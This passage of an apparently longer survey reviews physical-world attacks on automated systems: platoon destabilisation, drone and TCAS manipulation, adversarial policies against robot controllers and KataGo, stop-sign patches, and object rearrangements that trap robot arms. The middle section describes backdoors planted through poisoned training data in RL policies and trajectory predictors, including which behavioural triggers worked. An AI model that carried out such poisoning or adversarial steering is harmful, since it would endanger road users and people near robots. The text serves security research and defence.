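A platoon is string stable if the gain g from one vehicle to the next does not exceed 1 at any frequency, so disturbances do not grow along the platoon. With a gain of 1.1 per vehicle, an oscillation of 0.5 metres per second grows to 0.5 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 1.3 metres per second, after ten vehicles. String stability differs from ordinary stability, which means that a disturbance eventually dies out if nothing renews it.

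A simple following rule shows where the growth comes from. Suppose each vehicle sets its acceleration to

k₁ × (actual gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of the vehicle ahead − own speed)

For an oscillation of frequency ω, this rule gives

g² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + k₂²ω²)

The numerator is larger than the denominator whenever ω² is less than 2k₁. If the desired gap is fixed, slow oscillations therefore always grow, whatever values the designer chooses for k₁ and k₂.

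Increasing the desired gap with speed can solve this. If each vehicle adds h seconds of travel to its gap, oscillations don't grow as long as 2k₂h + k₁h² is at least 2. With k₁ = 0.25 and k₂ = 1, h must be at least about 0.9 seconds, which adds 22 metres to each gap at 90 kilometres per hour. Gaps that long would lose much of the benefit of a platoon, so designers often have the vehicles share their speed or acceleration by radio instead.

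In *Vehicular Platooning in an Adversarial Environment* (2015), Soodeh Dadras, Ryan Gerdes and Rajnikant Sharma showed that one malicious member can destabilize a platoon. The attacker changes the settings of its own following rule and varies its movement at a frequency that the platoon amplifies. In their model, the attack can work from any position in the line, and the oscillations can become large enough to cause crashes. They also showed that neither ordinary stability nor string stability guarantees the other, so a designer has to check both. These checks normally assume that every member follows the agreed rule, an assumption this attack violates.

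In a short platoon, amplification alone does little. With a gain of 1.1 per vehicle, the 0.5-metre-per-second oscillation grows to only 0.67 metres per second after three vehicles and takes about 25 vehicles to exceed 5 metres per second. An attacker could start with a larger oscillation, but that would be easier to notice. The simulated cruise-control crashes reported by Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues involved only three followers, but the attacker could brake as hard as the car allowed.

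It is also unclear how well a competent human driver would handle this situation. Human drivers amplify speed changes too, which is one reason traffic jams form without an obvious cause. At platoon distances, a person might not be able to follow safely. A fairer standard is whether the automated vehicles could detect the repeated oscillation and widen their gaps before it became dangerous.

### What the attacker needs

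| Setting | Knowledge | Equipment | Evidence for the physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | None in advance, but the attacker must be able to watch and provoke the victim repeatedly | A faster robot with accurate sensors | Simulations, plus real-life experiments mentioned without figures |
| Drone swarm | The mission and the coordination algorithm | At least one drone and a simulator for rehearsal | Simulations and three failures reproduced in a laboratory |
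| Platoon | How the other vehicles follow one another | One member vehicle with altered control software | Mathematical models |

The attack on one robot needs the least prior knowledge, but its repeated approaches could expose it. A swarm attacker can do most of the preparation away from the swarm. The platoon attacker may only have to vary its speed, but it must first join the platoon. A platoon that registers its members would have a record of who was driving.

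### Aircraft and drones

Airliners have a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by their transponder replies. If two aircraft are 6 kilometres apart and closing at 240 metres per second, they could collide in 25 seconds. One crew might then get a TCAS instruction to climb, which crews normally have to obey. Climbing at 8 metres per second for 20 seconds would raise the airliner 160 metres.

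Someone could in principle trigger this manoeuvre by actually flying towards an airliner. But climbing would be the correct response to a real danger, so the climb alone would not be a failure. The attacker would need a way to make the climb cause harm, and would also be risking their own aircraft in view of air traffic control. Forging transponder replies would be easier, but that is sensor spoofing.

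Small drones generally do not carry the position transmitters that airliners use. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* that US rules instead require Remote ID, a periodic broadcast of a drone's identity, position, speed and altitude, which they call highly unsecured. Even truthful broadcasts could help an attacker steer a drone by approaching it, since they contain much of what the attacker in the study by Li and colleagues had to measure. However, that attacker ideally took measurements many times a second, so the broadcasts alone might be too infrequent.

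Drones that follow people can have the opposite weakness of coming too close. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2026) developed FlyTrap, an umbrella with a computed pattern that draws a following drone close enough for someone to capture it or make it crash. The computed pattern makes this a patch attack, but an ordinary change of posture might have a similar effect on a simple drone that judges distance only by how tall its target looks in the camera image. If the target crouched to half their height, such a drone would halve its distance to restore the original size. A drone that also measured distance directly, or recognized the crouch, would not need to move.

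## Opponents whose permitted moves defeat learned policies

Most of the attacks on swarms and platoons exploit rules that engineers wrote. Other machines learn to act through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and gradually changes its behaviour to increase that reward. The result is a policy, a rule that turns each observation into an action.

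An attacker can search a learned policy for weaknesses by training an opponent against it, even though the policy has no readable instructions to study. The attacker takes a frozen copy of the victim, which no longer learns, and trains a second agent to beat it using only actions that the rules permit. The winning behaviour is called an adversarial policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, found such behaviour in contests between simulated robots. They consider a frozen victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

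### Why the victim's observations are genuine

Gleave and colleagues treat the contest as a two-player game that moves from one state to the next. In state s, the adversary chooses an action a from its permitted set, the victim chooses an action b, and the next state is

s′ = T(s, a, b)

where T stands for the laws of physics or the rules of the game, and may include chance. Because the victim is frozen, b comes from a fixed policy π, so the next state is T(s, a, π(s)). Only a is left to choose. The adversary therefore has an ordinary one-player learning problem, which is to choose the actions that maximize its expected total reward

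R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is its reward at step t, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

In this game, the attacker chooses an action a, the transition function T determines what happens, and the victim observes a state that actually occurred. The attacker does not add an alteration v to the victim's input, as in the usual formula for adversarial examples. In traffic, for example, a driver can change another car's camera image by moving, but cannot make a building disappear from it.

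### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

The victims were agents that other researchers had trained and published. They had learned by self-play, competing against older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each agent observed its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and had no access to the victims' internals.

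In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of games against the runner, while an adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a penalty shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper also stayed on the ground and did better against the typical kicker than ordinary goalkeepers.

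In sumo, a wrestler that falls over loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two, less often than ordinary opponents did.

Unfamiliarity with strange opponents does not by itself explain why the victims failed in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. Gleave and colleagues had the victims play against a limp robot and one that moved at random, and these opponents won less than 1% of games. In the shoot-out, they won 30% to 50%, which makes the adversarial goalkeeper's success less impressive.

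The most informative test hid the opponent from the runner by replacing the opponent's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. As expected, a normal blocker then won more often, taking 78% of games instead of 47%. But a runner that could not see the adversary won 99% of games against it.

This result shows that the runner could still have succeeded, because it nearly always did when it could not see the adversary. The failure is also of the first grade, since running as if the opponent were in its usual place was still correct. Both points are hard to establish for most semantics-preserving attacks.

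Victims were less vulnerable when both robots had four-legged "ant" bodies. Describing an ant's joint positions takes 15 numbers, compared with 24 for a humanoid's, and Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary does better when it controls more of what the victim observes. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut that adversary's win rate to around 10%, but a runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. A runner trained against both did better, but still lost to the normal blocker in 57% of games, roughly ten points more than before. When Gleave and colleagues trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, these won at least as often as the first one had, but by lying in the way and tripping the runner. Retraining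 may therefore have removed the original confusion and left a more ordinary weakness, since a person can also trip over someone on the ground.

These were all zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Gleave and colleagues avoided cooperative tasks such as driving because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in them. For example, a driver who refuses to clear a junction will delay even an optimal driver.

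*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports an extreme case in a coin-collecting game where players can benefit from cooperating. Ordinary adversarial training reduced every victim's score to zero because the adversary learned to collect no coins, which sabotaged the game for both players. The zero scores therefore provide no information about the victims. A modified method that rules out such sabotage still reduced one victim's reward to 4.6, compared with 240 when it played with its usual partner. The traffic rules in Acero, the program that searches for harmful driving manoeuvres, similarly exclude attacks that would defeat any driver.

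### Superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots were less capable than people, so more skill might have removed their weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The program receives the exact position of every stone, and the game involves no sensors, friction or bystanders, so the results are useful here only as evidence on whether a stronger policy is also more robust.

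Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in visits. At 4,096 visits per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

The first adversary won on a technicality by leading KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. With a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

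The second adversary exploits a more serious flaw by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

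The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. The method worked even when the bot started with nine extra stones, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win. The adversary itself transferred poorly to two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% and 3.5% of games, but people have since used the method to beat several more.

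More search made KataGo lose less often, but at 10 million visits per move it still lost 72% of 50 games. A search of that size takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, which is too slow for a car that has to decide in a fraction of a second.

### Three attempts to protect the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set a small share of its training games to start from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The existing adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it used a slight variation of the same attack to win 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that had this training.

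Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For the first, they trained an adversary and KataGo against each other in turn for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of neural network that processes the board differently from KataGo's.

| Program | Protection | Visits per move | Games lost to a ring attack |
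|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Still more, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Retrained KataGo | Nine rounds against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The percentages show that every defended program remained beatable, but they don't rank the defences, because the amount of search and the effort put into each attack varied. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which the December 2023 version needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but became less effective with more search.

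The nine rounds of training made the program harder to beat. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one known attack took little computing power, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training against them, which limited how many the program could learn from.

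The new attacks varied the size of the ring and the stones inside it. A human player would find these differences minor and each attack about equally easy to answer, but the program's defence against one variation did not carry over to the next. Since changing the type of network did not help either, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only meets opponents that play as it does may never have to learn what a ring of stones is.

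These experiments are strong evidence that superhuman skill in normal play does not guarantee robustness. Skill may still help, because more search and more defensive training both made attacks harder. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in autonomous vehicles could have dire consequences, but they tested only Go programs. An attacker would also find it much harder to practise on the road than in Go, where a failed attack only loses a game.

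### Backdoors that ordinary behaviour triggers

An adversarial policy exploits a weakness that arose by accident in training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates the weakness by tampering with the training, so that the model works normally until a particular trigger appears. The trigger can be a pattern in an image or an action by another agent.

In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) planted such backdoors in robots that play the same kinds of contests Gleave and colleagues studied. An opponent triggered the backdoor by standing still for a moment. In their scenario, the user downloads the policy from a malicious developer or pays that developer to train it.

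The developer first trains one policy to win and another to lose as quickly as possible. A third policy then learns to imitate the winner in normal games and the loser after the trigger. It has a memory, so it keeps losing after the opponent starts moving again, but it has to lose quickly because the memory fades. The losing policy failed in 12% to 51% fewer steps than a robot that did nothing.

Across four games, the trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17% to 37%. Some of those wins became draws, so the victim's loss rate rose by only 4% to 33%. Without the trigger, the victim played about as well as a normal agent. Further training weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The effect is smaller than that of the adversary that beat the runner in 86% of games without any tampering, but the opponent in a backdoor attack only needs to know the trigger and requires no special skill.

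In the later *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the opponent uses a small additional network to choose when to perform the trigger, balancing the expected gain against the risk that someone notices the repeated behaviour.

Driving offers many possible backdoor triggers. Wang, Javed and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a learned system for controlling traffic congestion, in which one car triggered the backdoor by speeding up or slowing down. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) claims the first backdoor designed for models that forecast road users' paths.

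In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) compared several triggers for backdoors in a trajectory prediction model. The attacker can alter part of the training data but not the model itself. When the attacker later performs the trigger with a real car, the model wrongly forecasts that a different car nearby will brake or turn right. A simple manoeuvre is enough to trigger the backdoor, whereas attacks on an untampered prediction model need a precisely computed path.

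The researchers tested the predictor Autobot on nuScenes, the collection of recorded city driving. Some triggers worked badly:

- A car in a certain position was a poor trigger because ordinary traffic often puts cars there, so the model could not tell the two cases apart.
- Braking at a random position was hard for the model to learn. With 30% of the training data altered, its average error on ordinary traffic rose from 3.5 metres to more than 5, which a developer would probably notice.
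- Two cars moving in step worked well and barely affected ordinary forecasts, but the attacker would have to control both.

Braking in a particular position worked about as well as the two-car trigger but needed only one car. Altering 5% of the training data, about 1,600 of some 32,000 examples, made the model vulnerable without much increasing its error on ordinary traffic. The trigger worked even when the braking car was behind the car whose path the model was forecasting. A human driver would see no reason for the car in front to turn because the one behind it had slowed.

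Messaoud and colleagues measured forecasts on recorded traffic, so their results do not show how a planner would respond to false forecasts. An ordinary trigger is also risky for the attacker because an innocent driver may set it off and expose the backdoor.

On the road, a behavioural backdoor meets the conditions for a semantics-preserving attack, since the braking is real and the task is unchanged. But it requires prior access to the training data or the model, and the failure is weak evidence of how an untampered system would behave. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists backdoors separately from other attacks on planning and physical interaction.

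### A lead car that diverts the car behind it

JackZebra, the attack in *Beyond Crash*, uses a screen on the back of a lead car to steer the car behind towards a destination the attacker has chosen. A camera beside the screen watches the victim, and software switches between patterns that make it steer left, right or straight ahead. If the victim starts to turn off towards its original destination, the software selects a pattern that pulls it back. Like an adversarial policy, JackZebra responds to what the victim does, but its designers wrote the response rule by hand.

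JackZebra was tested in the CARLA simulator on two learned systems that drive mainly by camera: SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, and TCP, which uses an older type of neural network. It brought each of them to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. Longer diversions were harder. Across the two systems, it succeeded in 25 of 26 attempts on routes with one junction, but only 20 of 26 on routes with three.

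Some failures happened because the simulation software crashed. In others, a red light or other traffic kept the attacker from staying in front, or the road was too narrow for the two cars to line up. In a separate test of one route under 14 combinations of weather and light, the victim failed to follow the whole route in three. Heavy rain blurred the screen in two, and a low sun changed its colours in the third.

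A passenger might not notice anything wrong, because the diverted car braked hard less often than it did when driving the same routes normally, and it never ran a red light. However, it broke the stop-sign rule in two of five cases, because it stopped behind the attacker but not again at the line.

Smoothing suspicious areas of the camera image before the driving system used it reduced JackZebra's success on one-junction routes from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. This drop overstates the protection, because in four of the five failures the car completed 98% to 99% of the attacker's route before drifting away. Patterns computed for one version of TCP also worked well on two other versions, so an attacker might not need the victim's exact software.

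The physical evidence is much weaker. The researchers used small model cars indoors, with a phone displaying the patterns, and the victim car only had to drive straight ahead. The patterns turned its steering by an average of 10 to 20 degrees in the intended direction. This shows that the patterns can affect steering through a real camera, but the experiment had no junctions, traffic or destinations, so it doesn't show that anyone could divert a full-sized car across a city.

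JackZebra only partly fits the definition of a semantics-preserving attack. Its lead car is real and drives lawfully, but the attack relies on computed patterns. Vision-language-action models that control robot arms can fail without such patterns when someone merely rearranges the objects in front of them.

The paper does not report how often the victim would have followed the same lead car with a blank screen. If it sometimes would have, that part of the effect would come from driving alone and would be a semantics-preserving attack in the full sense.

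## Rearranged objects that make a robot's usual action dangerous

Suppose a household robot has to clear a desk and reaches first for a book. The job is easy if a heavy flowerpot stands beside the book, but if someone has moved the flowerpot onto the book, pulling the book out brings the flowerpot down. The instruction and the objects are the same in both cases, but in the second the robot has to lift the flowerpot off first. Liu, Lei and colleagues built EnvTrap to test whether learned robot controllers, mostly vision-language-action models, adapt to this kind of change.

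### What the attacker may do

The attacker can look at the scene and move objects before the robot starts, but cannot add or remove objects, change the instruction, access the model or tamper with the cameras. The attacker must leave the object the robot has to handle in place, and can move other objects by at most half a metre. Since the attack requires no access to the model, anyone who shares a kitchen, hospital ward or warehouse with the robot could carry it out.

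Let E_safe be the original scene and ΔE the rearrangement, so that the altered scene is E_trap = E_safe ⊕ ΔE. Let Y(π, I, E) be the outcome when a robot with policy π follows instruction I in scene E, and let h(Y) be 1 if that outcome is hazardous and 0 if it is not. The attack succeeds if

h(Y(π, I, E_safe)) = 0 and h(Y(π, I, E_trap)) = 1

The condition is that the robot causes no harm in the original scene but causes harm in the rearranged one, given the same instruction. A robot that stood still in the original scene would meet the first part. Liu and colleagues report a stricter attack success rate, which also requires the robot to complete the task in the original scene.

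### Three versions of every scene

EnvTrap tests each hazard in three matched scenes. In the desk example, the safe scene has an ordinary layout, and the robot can remove the book without harm. In the trap scene, the heavy object rests on the book. In the null-trap scene, someone has moved the same object next to the book, and nothing falls when the robot pulls.

The null-trap scene rules out the simpler explanation that a robot knocks things over merely because any rearrangement makes the camera image less familiar. If that were so, the robot would also cause accidents there.

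A hand-written list links types of action, such as picking, pouring or opening, to layout features that could make them dangerous. For each combination, a program places the objects in a physics simulator and keeps the scenes only if they pass three checks. The simulator first runs for 30 seconds without the robot, to check that the trap doesn't collapse by itself. It then carries out the usual action, which must cause the hazard in the trap scene and complete the task harmlessly in the other two scenes. Finally, all five volunteers must find the layouts plausible. This process produced 143 scene templates in seven families.

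### What the robots did

The table shows the simulation results. OpenVLA, π₀, RT-2 and RDT are vision-language-action models, and ACT is a policy that works from camera images without a large language model. Cosmos Policy and DreamZero are world models, which predict how a scene will change, so one might expect them to do better. The last column gives the stricter attack success rate.

| Model | Completed safe scenes | Hazard in trap scenes | Hazard in null-trap scenes | Attack success rate |
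|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.4% | 80.0% | 1.4% | 62.9% |
| π₀ | 95.7% | 92.9% | 0.0% | 87.1% |
| RT-2 | 84.3% | 81.4% | 0.7% | 67.1% |
| ACT | 85.7% | 84.3% | 0.7% | 78.6% |
| RDT | 88.6% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 74.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 85.7% | 81.4% | 0.7% | 55.7% |
| DreamZero | 80.0% | 86.4% | 0.0% | 60.7% |

The gap between trap and null-trap scenes is the strongest result, since it shows that unfamiliar layouts alone did not cause the accidents. The robots mostly acted as usual, taking the same first eight actions in the safe scene and the trap scene in 91% to 95% of the matched pairs.

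Liu and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. With about 140 trap episodes per model, the margins would be roughly 4 to 7 percentage points. Most of the models can't be ranked with margins that wide, but the gap is much too large for them to explain.

Ten volunteers each saw 30 scenes with the robot's instruction and judged whether the proposed action was safe. They were right 95.7% of the time, but being asked about safety prompted them to look for danger, while the robots had to notice it unprompted. The scenes were also all either safe scenes or traps, with no null-trap scenes, so a volunteer could have scored well by calling every strange layout dangerous.

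Liu and colleagues also tested OpenVLA, π₀ and RDT on physical robots, with one task from each family and 420 trials per type of scene. The robots caused a hazard in 82.4% of trap trials and 1.2% of null-trap trials, so the effect is not limited to simulation. They completed only 59.0% of the safe trials, which is lower than their hazard rate in the trap trials, presumably because knocking something over takes less skill than clearing a desk. If the two outcomes were independent, a robot would both complete the safe version and cause a hazard in the trap version in only about 49% of pairs.

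### Reasons for caution

EnvTrap is a new preprint, and other groups have had little time to repeat its experiments. Its scenes all passed a check that the usual action causes harm, so a robot that always acted as usual would trigger every trap. The hazard rates therefore measure how often robots take the usual action in these scenes, not how often a careless or malicious person's rearrangement would be dangerous.

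The scenes come from a hand-written list, so they contain only hazards that the researchers thought of. To partly address this, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 propose new hazards without seeing the list, and kept two: an object that falls when the robot opens a drawer, and an object in the path of a door. Three of the models caused a hazard in 101 of 120 trials. This result is encouraging for the method, although the door hazard repeats a mechanism already on the list.

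Only three of the seven families clearly fit the attacker's rules: pulling out a support, swinging a door into something, and reaching through an obstacle. Two others depend on how fast the robot moves or how firmly it grips, and it is unclear how moving the surrounding objects would change either. The remaining two involve putting plastic in a hot pan or a running microwave. If the instruction asks for that, the robot has no safe way to complete the task, so the case fails one of the conditions for a semantics-preserving attack. Leaving out the four doubtful families barely changes the result. In the other three, the five action policies still caused a hazard in 83% of simulated trap episodes.

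Liu and colleagues write that they used released versions of the vision-language-action models, but they do not say where they obtained RT-2, which Google developed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, describe OpenVLA as an open-source implementation of RT-2's approach, which suggests that the original may not have been openly available. The question of access is more serious for the test with GPT-5's hazards, because the researchers report training RT-2 on new tasks, which normally requires the model itself. The main finding does not depend on RT-2, since the other six models show the same pattern.

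Liu and colleagues also claim that models predict the consequences of an action hardly better than chance, even when they can answer questions such as whether one object supports another. They give no accuracy figures to support this claim, so it is weaker evidence than the recorded behaviour.

### Checking the consequences before acting

Liu and colleagues propose a second model that checks each action. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, on EnvTrap images paired with a proposed action and its consequence. If the checker predicts a hazard, it blocks the action and the robot has to plan again. Each check takes about 0.16 seconds and runs alongside the robot's other computation.

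In simulation, the checker reduced the average hazard rate in trap scenes across the five action policies by 76.3 percentage points, from about 83% to 7%. It also lowered the success rate in safe scenes from about 87% to 82%, with the largest drop for π₀, from 95.7% to 86.4%. On the physical robots, the hazard rate fell from 82.4% to 19.5% and overall task success hardly changed, although RDT's fell from 55.7% to 50.0%. Obstacles remained the hardest case, with hazards in 35% to 50% of trials despite the checker.

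On GPT-5's two hazards, which were not in the training data, the checker reduced the hazard rate from 84.2% to 24.2%, while success in safe scenes fell from 63.3% to 55.8%.

Given only a prompt about safety, the untrained Qwen model cut hazards for OpenVLA and π₀ to 20.3%, but the robots then completed just 67.2% of safe scenes. With the trained checker, hazards fell to 7.1% and the robots completed 81.8% of safe scenes. This suggests that a general vision-language model can recognize most of these dangers when asked, and that much of the benefit of training is fewer false alarms.

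Liu and colleagues describe the checker's timing inconsistently. They write that it runs before any irreversible action, but also that blocking the next action is enough. If the current action pulls out the book, blocking the next one is too late.

A more important gap is that the evaluation did not measure how often the robot completed the task safely in a trap scene. A robot can avoid the hazard by moving the flowerpot first or by never touching the book. If it never touches the book, the attacker has still kept it from clearing the desk, and the checker has turned a dangerous failure into semantic denial of service.

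### Other tests of hazard awareness

*RedVLA* is the work most similar to EnvTrap. It also keeps the instruction fixed, but the tester adds one object, such as a knife or a fragile cup. A program first places the object where the robot's arm is likely to pass or grip. If nothing goes wrong, it moves the object about a centimetre towards the point where the arm came closest, or where the gripper closed, and tries again up to ten times.

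The method caused the intended accident in 64.9% to 95.5% of simulated trials, depending on the model. The robots still completed their task in 39% to 62% of trials, sometimes while causing damage. The first placement, before any adjustment, caused the accident in 39% to 57% of single attempts, so an attacker might not need many rehearsals. In tests on physical robot arms, π₀ and π₀.₅ grasped a knife lying on the target object or knocked over cups in their path in more than 80% of trials, though each task had only ten trials.

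The most capable models in *RedVLA* were also the most likely to cause accidents. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of ordinary tasks and had the lowest accident rate, while an improved version completed 97.1% and had an accident rate 25.6 points higher. A less capable model may seem safe because it doesn't get far enough into a task to cause an accident.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is designed to show whether a robot avoids causing harm out of caution or only because it is clumsy. It has 51 risky scenarios, each matched with safe versions that need similar movements. For example, the robot may have to put a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stove in the risky one. Besides completed tasks, the researchers count how often the robot reaches the point just before the harm becomes irreversible. In simulation, π₀ completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous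 ones. It reached that point in 61% of the dangerous tasks, so counting only completed accidents would have missed nearly half of these cases.

On a physical robot arm, the same model completed 46.0% of safe tasks and 39.6% of dangerous ones, including handing a dangerous object to a mannequin that stood in for a baby. The model had been trained only on safe demonstrations. After Chen and colleagues added an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot declines and withdraws, the model completed only 0.4% of the dangerous tasks, and its completion rate on safe tasks rose slightly.

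That remedy may not carry over to EnvTrap. In *HazardArena*, the instruction changes along with the danger, so a robot can learn to refuse certain wordings. Chen and colleagues found that the remaining failures in simulation were concentrated in cases where the safe and dangerous versions were hard to tell apart. In EnvTrap the wording is identical, and the robot should usually complete the task differently rather than refuse it. Because *HazardArena* changes the instruction, it does not test semantics-preserving attacks.

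The two studies also report very different success rates for π₀ on safe tasks. Chen and colleagues trained it on their safe tasks, and it completed 36% of them in simulation. Liu and colleagues report 95.7% in safe scenes with the released version. Easier tasks could explain the difference, but its size is another reason to repeat the EnvTrap experiments.

The earlier *EARBench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested written plans instead of movements. It gave language models and vision-language models 2,636 descriptions or generated pictures of risky situations, with instructions such as heating food in a metal bowl in a microwave. On average, 95.75% of the plans contained the risk in question, and two kinds of safety prompt reduced this by only 4% and 14%. The instructions were designed to invite the risk, so the figure does not apply to ordinary chores. Another language model graded the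 plans, though its grades agreed well with those of human graders when it was given the hazard to look for.

*EARBench* tested models that are now outdated, including GPT-4o and Claude 3. *AGENTSAFE* (2026) covers later planners such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4. Newer models also seem to recognize many hazards when asked directly. In *HazardArena*, a larger Qwen3-VL model used to judge proposed tasks flagged an average of 77% of dangerous ones across seven categories and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones. But it flagged none of the threats to property, such as throwing away a wallet or a ring.

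### An attack or a missing skill

EnvTrap's traps fall under the second grade of semantics-preserving attacks, because rearranging the objects makes the robot's usual action wrong. This makes it harder to say that the attacker has fooled the robot. The simulated runner that fell over when it saw an opponent on the ground could already reach the finish line, and the attack disrupted that ability. A robot that pulls out the book, by contrast, may never have learned to check what is on top of it.

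*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) also supports the missing-skill explanation. In one of its tests, the robot saw a single object that was not always the one requested. Models trained end to end on robot movements tended to grasp the object even when it was the wrong one. A robot that grasps whatever is in front of it is unlikely to account for what will fall when it does. The result also makes EnvTrap's perfect target-identification scores less impressive, because a robot can reach for the right object without using the instruction much.

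Security definitions do not settle the question. The survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues classifies attacks by what the attacker corrupts first, and it has no obvious category for EnvTrap. Feng and colleagues use one definition of safety for both random faults and deliberate attacks.

The cause is better described as a missing skill, since a flatmate could put the flowerpot on the book while tidying, with the same result. It is also a security problem, because the skill is missing in a predictable way that an attacker can exploit.

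Teaching a model to take defensive steps directly may be difficult. Liu and colleagues also trained a vision-language-action model on these steps, without a separate checker. The model still caused hazards in 49.3% of trap scenes and completed the task in only 37.9% of safe scenes.

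## When a misled component leads to physical harm

When a robot arm pulls a book from under a flowerpot, the damage is immediate. In a car, a module's error passes through several stages before it affects the wheels, and it can disappear at any of them. A car may still brake at a stop sign that its detector missed in most frames. Many researchers never check for this. Shen and colleagues found in 2022 that only about a quarter of the attacks and defences they surveyed had been tested on a whole driving system. For camera-based object detection, the most popular target, the share was 7%. In a comparable survey of drone security, every attack had been tested on a whole system.

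### How a tracker absorbs missed detections

Suppose a tracker drops its record of a stop sign only after the detector misses the sign in ten frames in a row. If an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, the chance that it hides the sign in all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If each frame is independent, an attack that succeeds in 70% of frames has only a 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, chance of succeeding in ten in a row. Some trackers drop an object only after 40 consecutive missed frames, and even an attack with a 98% success rate would cause that many misses in a row only about 45% of the time.

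These figures apply to a single run of frames, but a car approaching a sign captures many overlapping runs. Over 60 frames, the 70% attack would produce ten misses in a row in about 39% of approaches, and the 90% attack in about 99%. However, the run has to end before the car must start braking, and the detector must not find the sign again too soon. It is also doubtful that misses are independent, as the formula assumes. Consecutive frames look nearly the same, so misses probably cluster, which would make long runs more common than the formula gives.

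An error may also be too brief to matter physically. If a false obstacle appears for a tenth of a second and the car immediately brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it slows by only 0.6 metres per second, or about 2 kilometres per hour.

### Stop signs that the car still obeyed

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how much of an attack's effect persists through the rest of the system in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They retested printed patches that hide stop signs from camera detectors. These patches are not semantics-preserving attacks, but they have to get past the same later stages as attacks that are.

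The researchers printed full-size signs for five combinations of attack and detector and filmed them on a real road at distances from 45 metres to 4. From the footage, they measured how often each detector detected the sign at each distance. A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign while the software randomly deleted detections to match the measured rates. The rest of the system consisted of a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and controllers that included openpilot's speed control method.

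On average, the attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames, and the most successful hid it in 71%. But none made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour in any setting where it stopped for an unaltered sign.

The main reason was where the attacks worked. A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of

v² / 2a

to stop. At 30 miles per hour and 6 metres per second squared, that is about 15 metres. Between 20 and 15 metres from the sign, one of the attacked detectors still saw it in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker knew about the sign in time. The attacks were strongest far away, where the car did not yet need the information.

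The 71% figure also overstates the attack's effect, because it comes from YOLOv2, an old detector that missed even unaltered signs more than 20 metres away. The detection rates at each distance imply that an unaltered sign would have scored about 66% by the same measure. For the newer YOLOv5, the figures are 41% with the attack and 26% without it.

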